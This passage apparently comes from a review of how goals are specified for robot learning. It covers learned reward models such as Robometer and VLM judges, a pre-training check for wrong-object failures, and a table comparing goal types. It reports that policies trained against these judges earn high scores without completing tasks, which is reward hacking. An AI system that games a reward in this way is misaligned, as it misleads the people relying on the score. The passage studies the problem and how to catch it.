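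Robometer doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. Its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for the wrong drawer and 0.32 over all attempts. Suppose that training balances reward against a penalty for changing the policy. If every attempt with outcome $c$ earns the same reward $r_c$, the best new policy satisfies

$$p_{\text{new}}(c) \propto p_{\text{old}}(c)\, e^{r_c/\beta},$$

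where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The other failures must average about 0.18. With $\beta = 1$, successes rise from 17% to 23% of attempts, wrong drawers rise from 14% to 18%, and other failures fall from 69% to 58%. Both of the higher-scoring outcomes replace attempts in which the robot achieved little.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training. An engineer labels some of the starting policy's attempts, then compares the average score of those that act on the wrong object with the score of the attempts they could replace. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. For the corrected images in the table, the simulator moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position. Robometer then scores the new image, so opening the wrong drawer earns nothing.

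They also tested a frozen similarity score between the final image and the instruction, which is close to GWM's cost. In smaller experiments that used this score or Robometer as the reward, wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 training runs, including some that used the similarity score. GWM's planner compares only 12 or 16 candidates in its main tests, so it has fewer chances to run into such errors than it would over thousands of training attempts.

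General-purpose models make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 giving the top score to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, using different models as judges. Robots reached 50% success on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini. Most failures came from behaviour that earned high scores without completing the task. With the paper's own judge, which was trained on imperfect and reversed attempts as well as expert videos, robots reached 50% on 24 tasks. They exploited this judge much more often when it was trained only on expert videos.

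### What each kind of goal leaves open

| Goal given as | What a person supplies | What remains ambiguous | How errors tend to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | A picture of the finished scene, and sometimes of stages on the way | Which details matter | The robot matches its arm or the background, or stalls far from the goal |
| Words | A sentence | Which object it means, and what counts as finished | The robot does the right action to the wrong object |
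| Examples of success | From five to thousands of labelled images, or successful demonstrations | Which shared features of the examples matter | The classifier accepts near misses or unfamiliar states |
| Numerical reward | A formula, and sensors or a simulator to compute it | Whether the formula covers everything the person wants | The robot earns a high score in an unwanted way, or rarely earns any reward and learns little |

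An exact numerical reward can still be the wrong one. Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward whenever the robot moved an object that the instruction didn't name, but this failed because successful attempts often nudged other drawers too. Sharma and colleagues trained a policy in an ordinary simulator for comparison. It completed most tasks too rarely to learn from a yes-or-no reward, so they had to write partial rewards for each step.

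The instruction "put the mug in the dishwasher" allows any slot, as the owner wants, but doesn't specify that the mug should be upside down. The owner could add that, but the judge might not detect the difference. A classifier could learn the difference from examples if the failures include upright mugs. Some systems combine several kinds of goal. PAKT uses both demonstrations and a classifier, and the adapter of Mylonas and Spyropoulos learns from reports of success but still takes a goal image.
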